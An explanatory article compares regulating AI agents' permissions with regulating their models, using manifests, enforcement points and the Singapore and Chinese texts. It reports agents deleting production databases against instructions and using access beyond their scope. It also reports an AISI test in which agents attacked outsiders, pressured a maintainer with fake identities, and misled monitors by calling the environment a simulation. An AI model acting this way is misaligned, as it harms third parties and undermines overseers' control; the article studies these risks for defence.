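# Regulating what AI agents are permitted to do, compared with regulating their models

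## What an AI agent's action space is and what a rule can target

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal by calling tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. It uses a model, usually a large language model, that takes in text and produces more text. The tools are ordinary programs that read files, query databases, send messages or make payments. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and automate office work. The agents' access ranges from reading a single folder to changing the servers a business runs on.

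A government that wants to limit the harm agents do can regulate the model or the agent's permissions. A model-side rule concerns how a developer trained the model, how capable it is, who may use it, or who may hold its weights (the numbers learned in training, which let whoever has them run and alter the model). A permission-side rule concerns which tools the agent may call, on which data, up to what amount and with whose approval. The developer, who trains the model, and the deployer, who puts an agent built on it to work, are often different companies, so the choice of target also determines who has to comply.

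### How an agent acts

A language model only produces output. *How tool use works*, a developer documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To act, the model needs a program around it, and the two take turns.

1. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each.
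2. The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The program checks the call against whatever rules its operator has set. It can let the call through, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves.
4. If the call passes, the program runs it. This is the moment when the email goes out or the file disappears.
5. The program returns the result to the model, which either asks for another tool or finishes.

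OpenAI documents the same loop for developers who use its GPT models. Neither company's basic version includes the check in step 3, so whoever writes the surrounding program has to add it. Both companies provide features that help with this. OpenAI, for instance, has a setting that restricts the model to a subset of the listed tools.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a more elaborate set of rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first match. A broad "deny" therefore overrides a narrow "allow". If the operator denies a whole tool, the software removes it from the list of tools it gives the model. Operators can also add scripts, called hooks, which run before the software checks these rules. According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the same software, a hook can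 block a call, but a hook's approval does not override a "deny" rule.

Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the deployer sees only the results. A rule that bound only deployers would not cover Anthropic when it runs those tools.

### Action space, autonomy and capability

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, defines an agent's action space as the range of actions it can take, which depends on "the tools it is allowed to use and permissions on those tools". Two agents with the same database tool can differ greatly if one can only read records and the other can overwrite them. The framework also distinguishes agents by whether their tools reach a sealed test environment, the organisation's own systems or other people's systems.

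The definition is less useful when the tool is a whole computer. A "computer use" agent uses a screen, mouse and keyboard, so it can do roughly what a person could do at that machine. A regulator learns very little from its list of tools, which has only one entry.

Autonomy, which is separate from action space, is the extent to which the agent, rather than a person or a fixed script, decides which permitted actions to take. IMDA illustrates the difference with two software engineering agents. One can search and read any file while diagnosing a fault but cannot write to anything, so it has a small action space and a lot of autonomy. The other can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step, which gives it a large action space and little autonomy.

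Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, make the same distinction and use "agency" to mean what the system can perceive and affect. They grade autonomy and agency in five levels each, and put payments at the top of the agency scale, along with final submissions and other actions that are hard to undo. Their most useful observation is that who authorises an action doesn't change how reversible it is. A payment to a fraudster is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it. They also argue that autonomy and agency constrain each other in practice. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to catch its errors, so the smaller its action space should be. That seems right, but they support it with a design argument and a sketched curve rather than measurements.

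Permission systems tend to handle both dimensions in one place. Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce these systems to what the agent can touch and when it must ask for permission. A rule on permissions can set either one.

Capability, by contrast, is what the model could do if someone gave it the means, and it comes from training. A very capable model that can describe a bank transfer in detail still needs a payment tool to make one, and with that tool even a mediocre model can empty an account.

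### An invoice-paying agent

Suppose a company deploys an agent to deal with its suppliers' invoices. The company writes down the agent's permissions in a permission manifest, a machine-readable declaration of the permissions a piece of software asks for or holds. A short one could look like this:

```
{
  "agent": "invoice-payer",
  "default": "refuse",
  "permissions": [
    { "tool": "invoices", "operation": "read" },
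    { "tool": "payments", "operation": "pay",
      "payee": "account on supplier list",
      "max_per_payment_eur": 10000,
      "human_approval_above_eur": 1000 }
  ]
}
```

The second line makes the manifest an allowlist, so the software blocks any action the manifest doesn't list. A €600 payment to a listed supplier goes through, a €4,000 payment waits for a person's approval, and a €12,000 payment fails even if someone in the finance department would have approved it. The payee, the cap and the permitted operation together make up the payment tool's scope. The approval line instead limits the agent's autonomy over payments inside its action space. The agent cannot edit the supplier list because nothing in the manifest allows it to. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which software gets only the access its task needs.

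Suppose a fraudster hides a line of text in an invoice, claiming that the supplier's bank details have changed and asking the agent to register the new account and pay €9,500 to it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and IMDA lists it among the standard risks of agents. If the model follows the instructions, what happens next depends on the manifest.

| Manifest | Result when the forged invoice fools the model |
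|---|---|
| Read invoices only | The agent passes a wrong account number to a bookkeeper. No money moves. |
| As written above | The software refuses the payment, because the account is not on the list. |
| As above, plus permission to edit the supplier list | The agent adds the fraudster's account. The €9,500 waits for approval, but a forged invoice for €950 would go through. |
| The same, without the cap or the approval line | The €9,500 leaves at once, and a larger sum would too. |

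The model is identical in every row, with the same weights, training compute and test scores. The original manifest also has a gap. It does not limit the number of payments, so eleven payments of €950 to a listed supplier would move €10,450 without anyone's approval.

IMDA's framework describes something close to this in a case study of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that runs its monthly payroll through an agent. Before each run, the human resources director issues the agent a credential for that cycle only. The credential specifies which employee records the agent can use, sets the thresholds for expense claims, and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Protected hardware then checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and account numbers stay inside the hardware, so the agent works with reference codes and has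 no personal data to leak. This is a company's description of its own product, and IMDA doesn't report anyone trying to break it, but it shows that a cap of this kind is practical.

### Instructions, filters and enforced limits

A manifest states rules but can't enforce them on its own. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a small file in which a website's owner lists what visiting agents may do. One sample entry lets agents post at most ten times an hour, and another requires a person's confirmation before an agent follows links. They model it on robots.txt, the file that site owners have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. They acknowledge that, as with robots.txt, nothing technical stops a program from ignoring the file. The big search engines comply with robots.txt because it suits them, but data scrapers often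 don't.

An instruction in the prompt is an even weaker limit. If the company wrote "never pay more than €10,000" in the prompt, large payments would be less likely but still possible, because the payment tool would carry one out if the model called it. Anthropic draws the same distinction for Claude Code, where the software enforces permission rules, while instructions only shape what the model tries to do. IMDA likewise advises organisations to block a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

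Coding agents have reportedly deleted live databases despite instructions meant to prevent it. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing wiped a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told it not to proceed without human approval, according to his posts, as reported by Fortune (2025). In April 2026, a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. That agent had standing instructions against destructive commands, according to Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

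In the PocketOS case, the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details and used an access token (a password for programs) that it should have needed only for a narrow purpose. Techzine, relying on the founder's account, reported that the token gave broad powers over the company's cloud hosting. The agent's action space was therefore everything the token let it do, regardless of what anyone at PocketOS had intended or written down.

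An output filter is a third kind of control, distinct from instructions and permissions. It is a separate program, often a model itself, that reads what the first model produces and blocks what looks harmful. IMDA classes such filters as "guardrails", separately from access controls and human approvals. Filters suit risks that are hard to capture in a fixed rule. A good filter might flag an invoice from a listed supplier for goods that never arrived, which no payment cap would catch. But it could also miss that invoice, whereas the cap blocks a €12,000 payment whatever the invoice contains.

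### Where the refusal happens

Even a genuine permission limit is only as effective as its enforcement point, the place where the forbidden action is blocked. The invoice agent has at least three possible enforcement points: the agent's own software, the operating system of the machine it runs on, and the bank that receives the payment order.

Detailed rules are easiest to write in the agent's own software, but they are also easiest to get past there. For example, Anthropic notes that a rule blocking Claude Code from running commands that begin with "git push", which publish code, does not block "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic concludes that such a rule is not a security boundary and advises users who need one to rely on the operating system. Claude Code also has a mode that skips all permission prompts. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines, and administrators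 can disable it.

The operating system's limits apply however the agent words a command. A University of Vermont help page for staff and students compares these limits with rules in the agent's software. The operating system's limits also cover every program the command starts. But in this product users can widen some of them through their own settings, whereas they cannot override an administrator's "deny" rule in the agent's software, so who controls the settings matters as much as which layer enforces the limit.

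An operating system can block all traffic to the bank, but it is poorly placed to tell a €600 order from a €60,000 one. The bank sees the amount and the payee, so it can apply a limit whichever model or software sent the order. It may not see whether a person or an agent is behind the request. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) call platforms that turn digital requests into real-world results the last major chokepoint before harm, but warn that these platforms often cannot tell AI-driven transactions from others. A special rule for agents would require the bank to make that distinction, while a cap on all orders from one account would not.

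### What a rule can target

Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI rules by the actor they bind, in seven stages from chip makers to end users. Sorting rules by what they regulate is more helpful for comparing rules on models with rules on permissions, since one developer can face separate rules on how it trains a model, where it sends the weights and whom it serves.

| Target | Example of a rule | Who complies | Effect on the invoice agent |
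|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Test and report on any model trained with more than a set amount of computation | Developer | The same whatever its manifest contains |
| Weights | Obtain a licence before sending weights abroad | Whoever holds the weights | Decides whether the company can run the model on its own machines |
| Access to the model | Check customers' identity and turn some away | Developer or cloud provider | Decides whether the company can rent the model |
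| Tools and permissions | Require human approval for payments above a set sum | Deployer, tool maker or bank | Rewrites the manifest |
| Use | Ban AI from deciding who gets a loan | Deployer or user | None while it pays invoices; a ban if it starts on loans |
| The company | Hold a licence and name a responsible manager | The whole firm | Covers every agent the firm runs |

Rules in the higher rows are less precise. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that restricting chips hits medical research as hard as weapons work. The same problem applies to models, since a rule on training cannot distinguish the read-only invoice agent from the one that can make unlimited payments. But such a rule can reach harm that needs no tools. A model that discusses virology in detail could help someone build a weapon or speed up a vaccine, and a manifest would not prevent either because the model only produces text.

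### Five questions for every rule

A rule can have a sensible target and still fail in practice. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest asking of any AI rule whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and what the consequences of a breach are. They add that the number of firms matters. A fifth question is whether the rule can be evaded.

1. Whom does the rule bind, and how many of them are there?
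2. What can an inspector examine?
3. When does the rule bite: before training, before release, at each action, or after the harm?
4. What sanction follows a breach?
5. How can the developer, the deployer or the user get round it?

Suppose a rule barred agents from paying out more than €1,000 without a person's approval. Applying it to deployers would cover every business with such an agent, including small shops, while applying it to banks would cover few enough firms for a regulator to supervise. Model-side rules usually start with an advantage here, because few companies train the largest models and even fewer make the chips they run on. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent.

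An inspector can learn more by telling the agent to make a forbidden payment and seeing whether it fails than by reading the manifest. As the PocketOS case shows, a manifest proves little if the agent holds a key that allows more than the manifest lists. IMDA recommends that deployers run this kind of test before an agent goes live.

Timing matters for payments because they are hard to reverse. A bank can refuse a payment before the money leaves, while a fine comes months later. The size of the fine may also matter less than one would expect, since Curl and Rozenshtein cite deterrence research which found that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. Certainty is hard to achieve when a rule binds thousands of small deployers.

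The developer of the payment software could try to evade the rule by calling the software a script rather than an agent. The deployer could split a €4,000 invoice into five payments of €800, or let the agent log in as an employee so that the bank sees a human customer. The person whose approval the rule requires could click "yes" within two seconds every time, which would satisfy the wording of the rule but add almost nothing to safety. IMDA suggests that organisations watch for this by tracking how often reviewers reject a request and how quickly they answer.

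## How well permission limits contain a general-purpose agent

### What a hard limit guarantees

If a tool isn't on an agent's list, or the enforcement point refuses the call, the action doesn't happen, even if the model misread its task, followed a forged instruction or produced a harmful plan unprompted. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, the Amazon Web Services engineer Marc Brooker argues that safety limits therefore belong outside the agent, in ordinary software that behaves the same way every time. Better prompts and training raise an agent's success rate, but people use agents because they improvise, which makes their behavior hard to guarantee.

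In Brooker's design, the agent runs in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is a gateway that checks every tool call against a written policy. Suppose the policy for a shop's refund agent allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price. If the shop has 1,000 orders averaging €40, the agent can't refund more than €40,000. That limit is guaranteed whatever text an attacker feeds the model, but losing €40,000 could still ruin a small shop.

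The guarantee also covers only what the policy states. Brooker's sample policy permits any refund below 500 and applies to each call separately, so twenty refunds of 499 would pass, for a total of 9,980. To enforce one refund per order, the gateway or the refund tool would need a record of earlier refunds.

### Permission and authority

In work on secure software, the computer scientist Mark Miller distinguished a program's permissions (what it may use directly) from its authority (what it can bring about, including through other programs and people). An agent may have permission to edit a company's code but not to change its servers. If the company automatically installs that code on its servers, the agent also has authority over them. Similarly, the read-only invoice agent has some authority over payments if the bookkeeper pays whatever it reports.

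*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, makes a similar distinction. In its example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records and emails it to a named recipient. The assistant needs permission to read the records, but it may also pass them to an outside processing service, share a draft with a reviewing agent and release the final text. Each of these is a separate disclosure, and permission to read a document doesn't imply permission to transmit it. Timing also matters, because a check made when the assistant queues the email won't stop it from going out if someone withdraws approval afterwards.

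A regulator therefore needs evidence of what each tool call does in the system that receives it, as well as the permission manifest. The manifest doesn't describe these effects, and the deployer may not know them.

### Combinations of allowed actions

An agent that reads a customer database and then sends an email may have leaked the database, even though each step is harmless on its own. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) use this example in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* to argue that many of the violations companies worry about arise from sequences of actions, so inspecting any single step won't find them.

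A person can review an allowlist of ten tools in a few minutes. But if the agent takes six steps and can use any of the ten tools at each, there are 10^6, or one million, possible sequences of tools, before counting the different inputs each tool accepts. A seventh step raises this to ten million. Approving the list permits all of these sequences, including the small fraction that are harmful.

Removing one of the two permissions would prevent the leak, but an agent that writes and circulates reports needs both. Limiting what each tool can do often helps more. If the agent can email only colleagues, letting it read the database first is much less dangerous. That limit doesn't work when the agent has legitimate reasons to email outsiders, so the rule then has to consider what the agent did earlier.

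Kaptein and colleagues propose to write such rules as functions of four inputs:

```
π(A, P, s*, Σ)  →  a number between 0 and 1
```

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is its path (the list of steps it has completed), s* is its proposed next action, and Σ is a record shared across all of the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that s* would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same output, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

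In this notation, a plain allowlist is a function that returns 0 if the tool is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't, and ignores everything else. Many existing rules do better. Brooker's refund policy and the invoice agent's manifest both check the amount, which is part of s*, but neither uses P.

A policy against leaks could work as follows. Each data source carries a sensitivity label from 0 to 4. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the policy returns the highest label the agent has read so far, divided by 4. An email sent before the agent has read anything scores 0. The same email scores 0.75 once the agent has opened a customer file labelled 3. A separate policy might limit the length of a task, with a score that rises steadily and reaches 1 at 50 steps, so that it returns 0.2 at step ten. The proposed formula combines them into the probability that the action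 breaks at least one policy:

```
v = 1 − (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8
```

If the score is 0.8, the organisation can end the task, ask a person, or require another step first. Kaptein and colleagues treat this choice as an optimisation problem in which the organisation maximises the expected value of its agents' completed tasks while keeping the expected number of violations below a budget B. The value of completed tasks has to be included because software that blocked every task would stay within the budget but do no work.

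The arithmetic is less precise than it looks. Multiplying the terms is correct only if the policies fail independently, so two policies that react to the same customer file would count it twice. The 0.75 is a ratio of labels somebody assigned, and nobody has checked it against how often such emails leak data. The paper lists calibration as an open problem and predicts that most rules in practice will be simple yes-or-no conditions, such as "no external email unless an approval is on record".

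Rules of this kind at least take few computing resources to enforce, because the software only has to store a few facts about each task, such as the highest sensitivity label so far, whether anyone has given approval, and the number of steps taken. The shared record Σ covers cases that involve several agents. In a bank, for example, an advisory agent might read about a pending deal and then pass a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a record that covers both would reveal the breach.

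The proposal is conceptual and has no test results, but other researchers have built systems that check an agent's history. Zhou and Zhang describe two of them. ToolFence traces where sensitive values in a call came from and limits the number of calls each agent can make. VIGIL checks the order of events and the flow of values between them. A call limit like ToolFence's would close the gap in the invoice agent's manifest, which capped each payment but not the number of payments. Both systems can enforce rules only about events they observe.

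### Code execution and computer use

An agent that can run its own code has, in effect, one very large permission. The allowlist may contain a single entry for running programs, but a program can do anything that the machine and its stored passwords allow. It may also do many things in what the checking software treats as one step. Kaptein and colleagues' scheme assumes that all the agent's actions pass through the checks, which they acknowledge is "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant". They add that, as of March 2026, most agents inside companies didn't have unrestricted code execution. However, coding agents do need to run code.

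Computer use has the same effect, because it lets the agent reach even functions that no programmer made available to software as a tool.

Deployers can respond by restricting the agent at the level of its account or machine, giving it its own account with few rights or letting its machine connect only to certain addresses. Brooker's isolated environment restricts connections in this way, so the agent can't bypass the gateway. The survey by Zhou and Zhang covers several research systems that work at this level, including one that inspects a browser's requests to websites and another that confines the programs supplying the agent's tools.

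These outer limits are imprecise, like those of the operating system that can't distinguish a €600 payment order from a €60,000 one. In web traffic, a cancellation and a change of delivery address may both appear as an update to order 512, so anyone writing a rule against cancellations has to know how that website works. A regulator could hardly write such rules for every website, but it could require deployers to give agents separate accounts with limited rights.

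### Approval by habit

Many deployers require a person to approve each sensitive action, which works only if the person reads the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. It attributes 80 of these to users who had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports belong to both groups.) The sample contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how common automatic approval is among all users.

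The best measurement of habit comes from a related activity, code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for calendar time, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Both findings are evidence against the explanation that the agents' code got better over those months. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the rise.

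The rise is modest, and even the experienced reviewers approved only about a third of what they saw. But code reviewers can take hours over a decision, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone who is waiting for the agent to continue. The percentages probably don't apply to permission prompts, but approval of those might also rise with experience.

There is also evidence that experienced users change how they supervise rather than simply stop paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code switch on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be sensible for code, which they can usually restore, but it is less sensible for payments, because the money has already gone by the time they interrupt.

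Refusing an agent's request blocks one call, but the agent may have other calls that lead to the same result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee had turned down several requests and watched the agent continue with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the boundary.

Better approval prompts would help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and that some give no context at all. Products give fuller information, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, only for other kinds of approval. Asking for approval less often would also help, if deployers chose the right moments. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always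 pauses the agent at a fixed step, from an escalation, where the agent decides that it needs help. Only the checkpoint is a hard limit, since an agent that has misjudged the situation may also misjudge whether to ask. Safin and Balta also suggest that agents write drafts or pending records wherever possible, so that a person can review something concrete before it becomes final.

### Automated checks and how to test them

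Software can take over some of the approvals. Progent, one of the best-known research systems, applies written rules to the tools an agent calls and the inputs it supplies, and requires approval before the agent can gain more permissions. It enforces these rules as firmly as any other hard limit. But the rules are hard to get right, particularly when a language model drafts them from a task description. Zhou and Zhang note that automatically generated checks are only as good as their translation from the original requirement.

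Other systems use a model to judge each action, which is more flexible but less certain. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites the AmPermBench benchmark, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond the user's request when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic tested the classifiers in Claude Code's "auto mode", which block dangerous actions without asking the user, on three real incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. It found that the classifiers would have stopped two of the three. A new set of live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. Three incidents are too few to give a meaningful success rate, and Anthropic chose the monitors after it knew what had gone wrong.

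A different group of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious incident. The reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitors accepted that description. A spending cap can't fail in this way because it applies regardless of the model's explanation.

Low attack rates on a benchmark can also mislead. If an agent resists every attack in the test, the permission rules may have blocked the attacks, or the model may have ignored them while the dangerous permission stayed open. A different model with the same permissions could then fail. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend that tests record the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what the agent did. Tests also have to measure how much useful work gets through, for the same reason that Kaptein and colleagues need more than a violation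 budget. The study of user-written policies compares them with individual approvals and automated review on four measures, which are a good model for such tests:

- how many of the necessary actions the agent completes
- how much overreach the rules block
- how many prompts the user sees
- how much time the user spends on them

### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse. They ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of these runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise.

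AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

No agent broke out of its test environment. The agents did all of this with access that AISI had given them, and AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. Staff had granted internet access with downloads in mind, but it also let the agents write to strangers. AISI has since started adding finer network controls to these exercises, along with monitoring that can block actions during a test.

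In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples (12%), whereas blocking the connection would have stopped the attack in all of them.

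The researchers then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
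| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5. OpenAI's got worse, with rates rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's rate might have been higher in an environment with fewer practical obstacles, because its reasoning mostly cited such obstacles.

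The comparison is uncertain for two other reasons. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers and users intend), so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would remain outside a test. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated, so its behaviour on a real network might differ.

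Anthropic's own incidents had a similar cause, except that the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and a misconfiguration gave it to them. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned, but also says that Claude should behave properly when other safeguards fail. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored far lower in AISI's scenarios, at 1% and 0.3%, so their good results there may depend heavily on the set-up.

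The access and the model jointly caused these incidents. Without an internet connection, the model that attacks in 60% of runs is as harmless to outsiders as the one that never attacks, but with a connection the choice of model matters a great deal. Permissions limit how much harm an agent can do, and the model affects how often the agent gets near that limit. A deployer who can set tight permissions, as in the refund example, doesn't need to know much about the model. If the task requires the open internet or a whole computer, the deployer depends on the model's behavior, which only the developer can do much to change.

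### When the user runs the model

So far the deployer has wanted the limits to work. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, asks what happens when that isn't so. The paper, dated September 2026, rates 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use, including monitoring, identity checks and permission gates. It classes permission gates as ready to deploy, since the major commercial providers already offer the necessary technology. It then rates each mechanism against adversaries with low, medium and high capability, where "high" means roughly the resources of a state. These are the ratings for permission gates:

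| Who is trying to defeat the gate | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| A user of the deployer's service | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Someone who retrains the model | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |

The ratings are lowest in the deployer's row because a skilled enough deployer can run the model on its own machines, away from the provider's controls. None of the 20 mechanisms gets an adequate rating against a highly capable deployer. Sandboxing, which confines the agent's tools to an isolated environment, gets a partial rating against a deployer of medium capability, slightly better than permission gates.

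These ratings are one researcher's judgements and don't come from experiments. A second rater assessed the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but that check didn't cover the ratings in the table. The ratings describe models that commercial providers serve. Ansari treats an open-weight model on someone's home computer as a gap in coverage and doesn't rate it separately, but notes that it has no shared monitoring. The user of such a model is also its deployer, and can change or remove any permission rule in the agent's software.

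Retraining the model threatens fewer controls than the table suggests. Ansari deliberately scored each mechanism as a whole, including any part that relies on the model's cooperation, and gave no credit for controls outside the model. Those controls can survive retraining, and some also survive self-hosting. Someone who self-hosts an open-weight agent can delete the payment cap from its manifest, but the bank will still refuse a transfer above the account's limit.

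## Singapore and China: the first government texts on agents' permissions

So far, permission limits have been engineering choices that a deployer could make or skip. In 2026 two governments published texts about them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January and version 1.5 in May. Three Chinese agencies issued their *Implementation Opinions* on agents on 8 May. The texts' provisions on risk mostly concern what an agent may do and who approves it, not how a developer trained the model. Neither text penalizes a company whose agent has too much access. China has since added a binding rule for agents preinstalled on phones.

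### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA wrote its framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA advises these organisations to decide first whether a task suits an agent, by asking how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. It lists factors for likelihood and severity, and the table applies them to the invoice agent with its original manifest.

| Factor | What raises the risk | The invoice agent |
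|---|---|---|
| Domain | Little tolerance for error | High: payments have to be right |
| Sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential records | Moderate: suppliers' bank details |
| External systems | Contact with systems that outsiders run or write to | High: it reads outsiders' documents and sends orders to a bank |
| Scope of actions | Writing as well as reading, or a wide choice of tools | Moderate: it can pay, but only from a short list of actions |
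| Reversibility | Actions that are hard to undo | High: the company may never recover a payment |
| Autonomy | Freedom to choose the steps | Moderate: it pays alone up to €1,000 |
| Complexity | Long tasks, or several agents working together | Low: one agent with a routine task |
| Outside supplier | Little view of how the agent works | Depends on whether the company bought it |

Access to external systems counts towards both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Such an agent can leak data or overload somebody else's service, and it is more exposed to forged instructions. Reversibility depends on both the action and its consequences. An agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but it can't easily undo a contract.

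IMDA doesn't assign weights to the factors, so two careful assessors could reach different verdicts on the same agent. None of the factors concerns the model's capability or training. IMDA says the list is not exhaustive, but this omission matters because the models in the AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios behaved very differently with the same access. A deployer who scored only IMDA's factors would have rated them as equally risky.

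### Least privilege, identity and the user's own permissions

Once an organisation has chosen a task, IMDA advises it to apply least privilege. For example, a coding assistant that already has the current software documentation may not need web search. IMDA also suggests splitting agents by existing department, so that the IT helpdesk's agent can't reach personnel records. Where an organisation must rely on prompts or other soft limits instead of hard access controls, IMDA recommends extra monitoring or human review.

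These limits work only if the organisation knows which agent is acting. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and tying that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central register should issue the identities and track each agent's permissions. The records should also show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. If the invoice agent logged in with an employee's password, the company's records would attribute the agent's payments to the employee.

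IMDA also gives a rule of thumb that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. Otherwise people could use agents to get around their own access controls. Suppose a clerk may pay up to €5,000, and the agent's manifest allows payments of up to €10,000 with human approval but doesn't specify whose. If the clerk can approve the agent's requests, she can use it to make a €9,000 payment she couldn't make herself. The company could lower the agent's cap to €5,000 when it works for her, or send larger payments to someone authorized to approve them.

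This is harder when several people share an agent, because its permissions then have to change with the user. IMDA acknowledges that current authorisation systems usually have fixed scopes and that login systems are designed for a single individual. These systems also don't work well with agents that start other agents and pass them tasks. In the meantime, IMDA recommends permissions that expire after a set time or at the end of a session and that the agent can't transfer.

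The user's permissions are only an upper limit on the agent's. If a finance director has authority over every company account, an agent with the same authority would be within that limit but have far more access than it needs to pay invoices.

### Dayos: three tiers of IT tickets

The framework's most detailed example of setting permissions by risk comes from Dayos, a business automation company based in Singapore. Dayos replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent that reads each request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before the agent went live, the company scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

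| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a fix and carry it out once the person who filed the ticket confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Installing software on live systems, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

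The agent would therefore close 600 of 1,000 tickets without an engineer, prepare 300 for an engineer's approval and leave 100 alone. For tier 1, it records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees.

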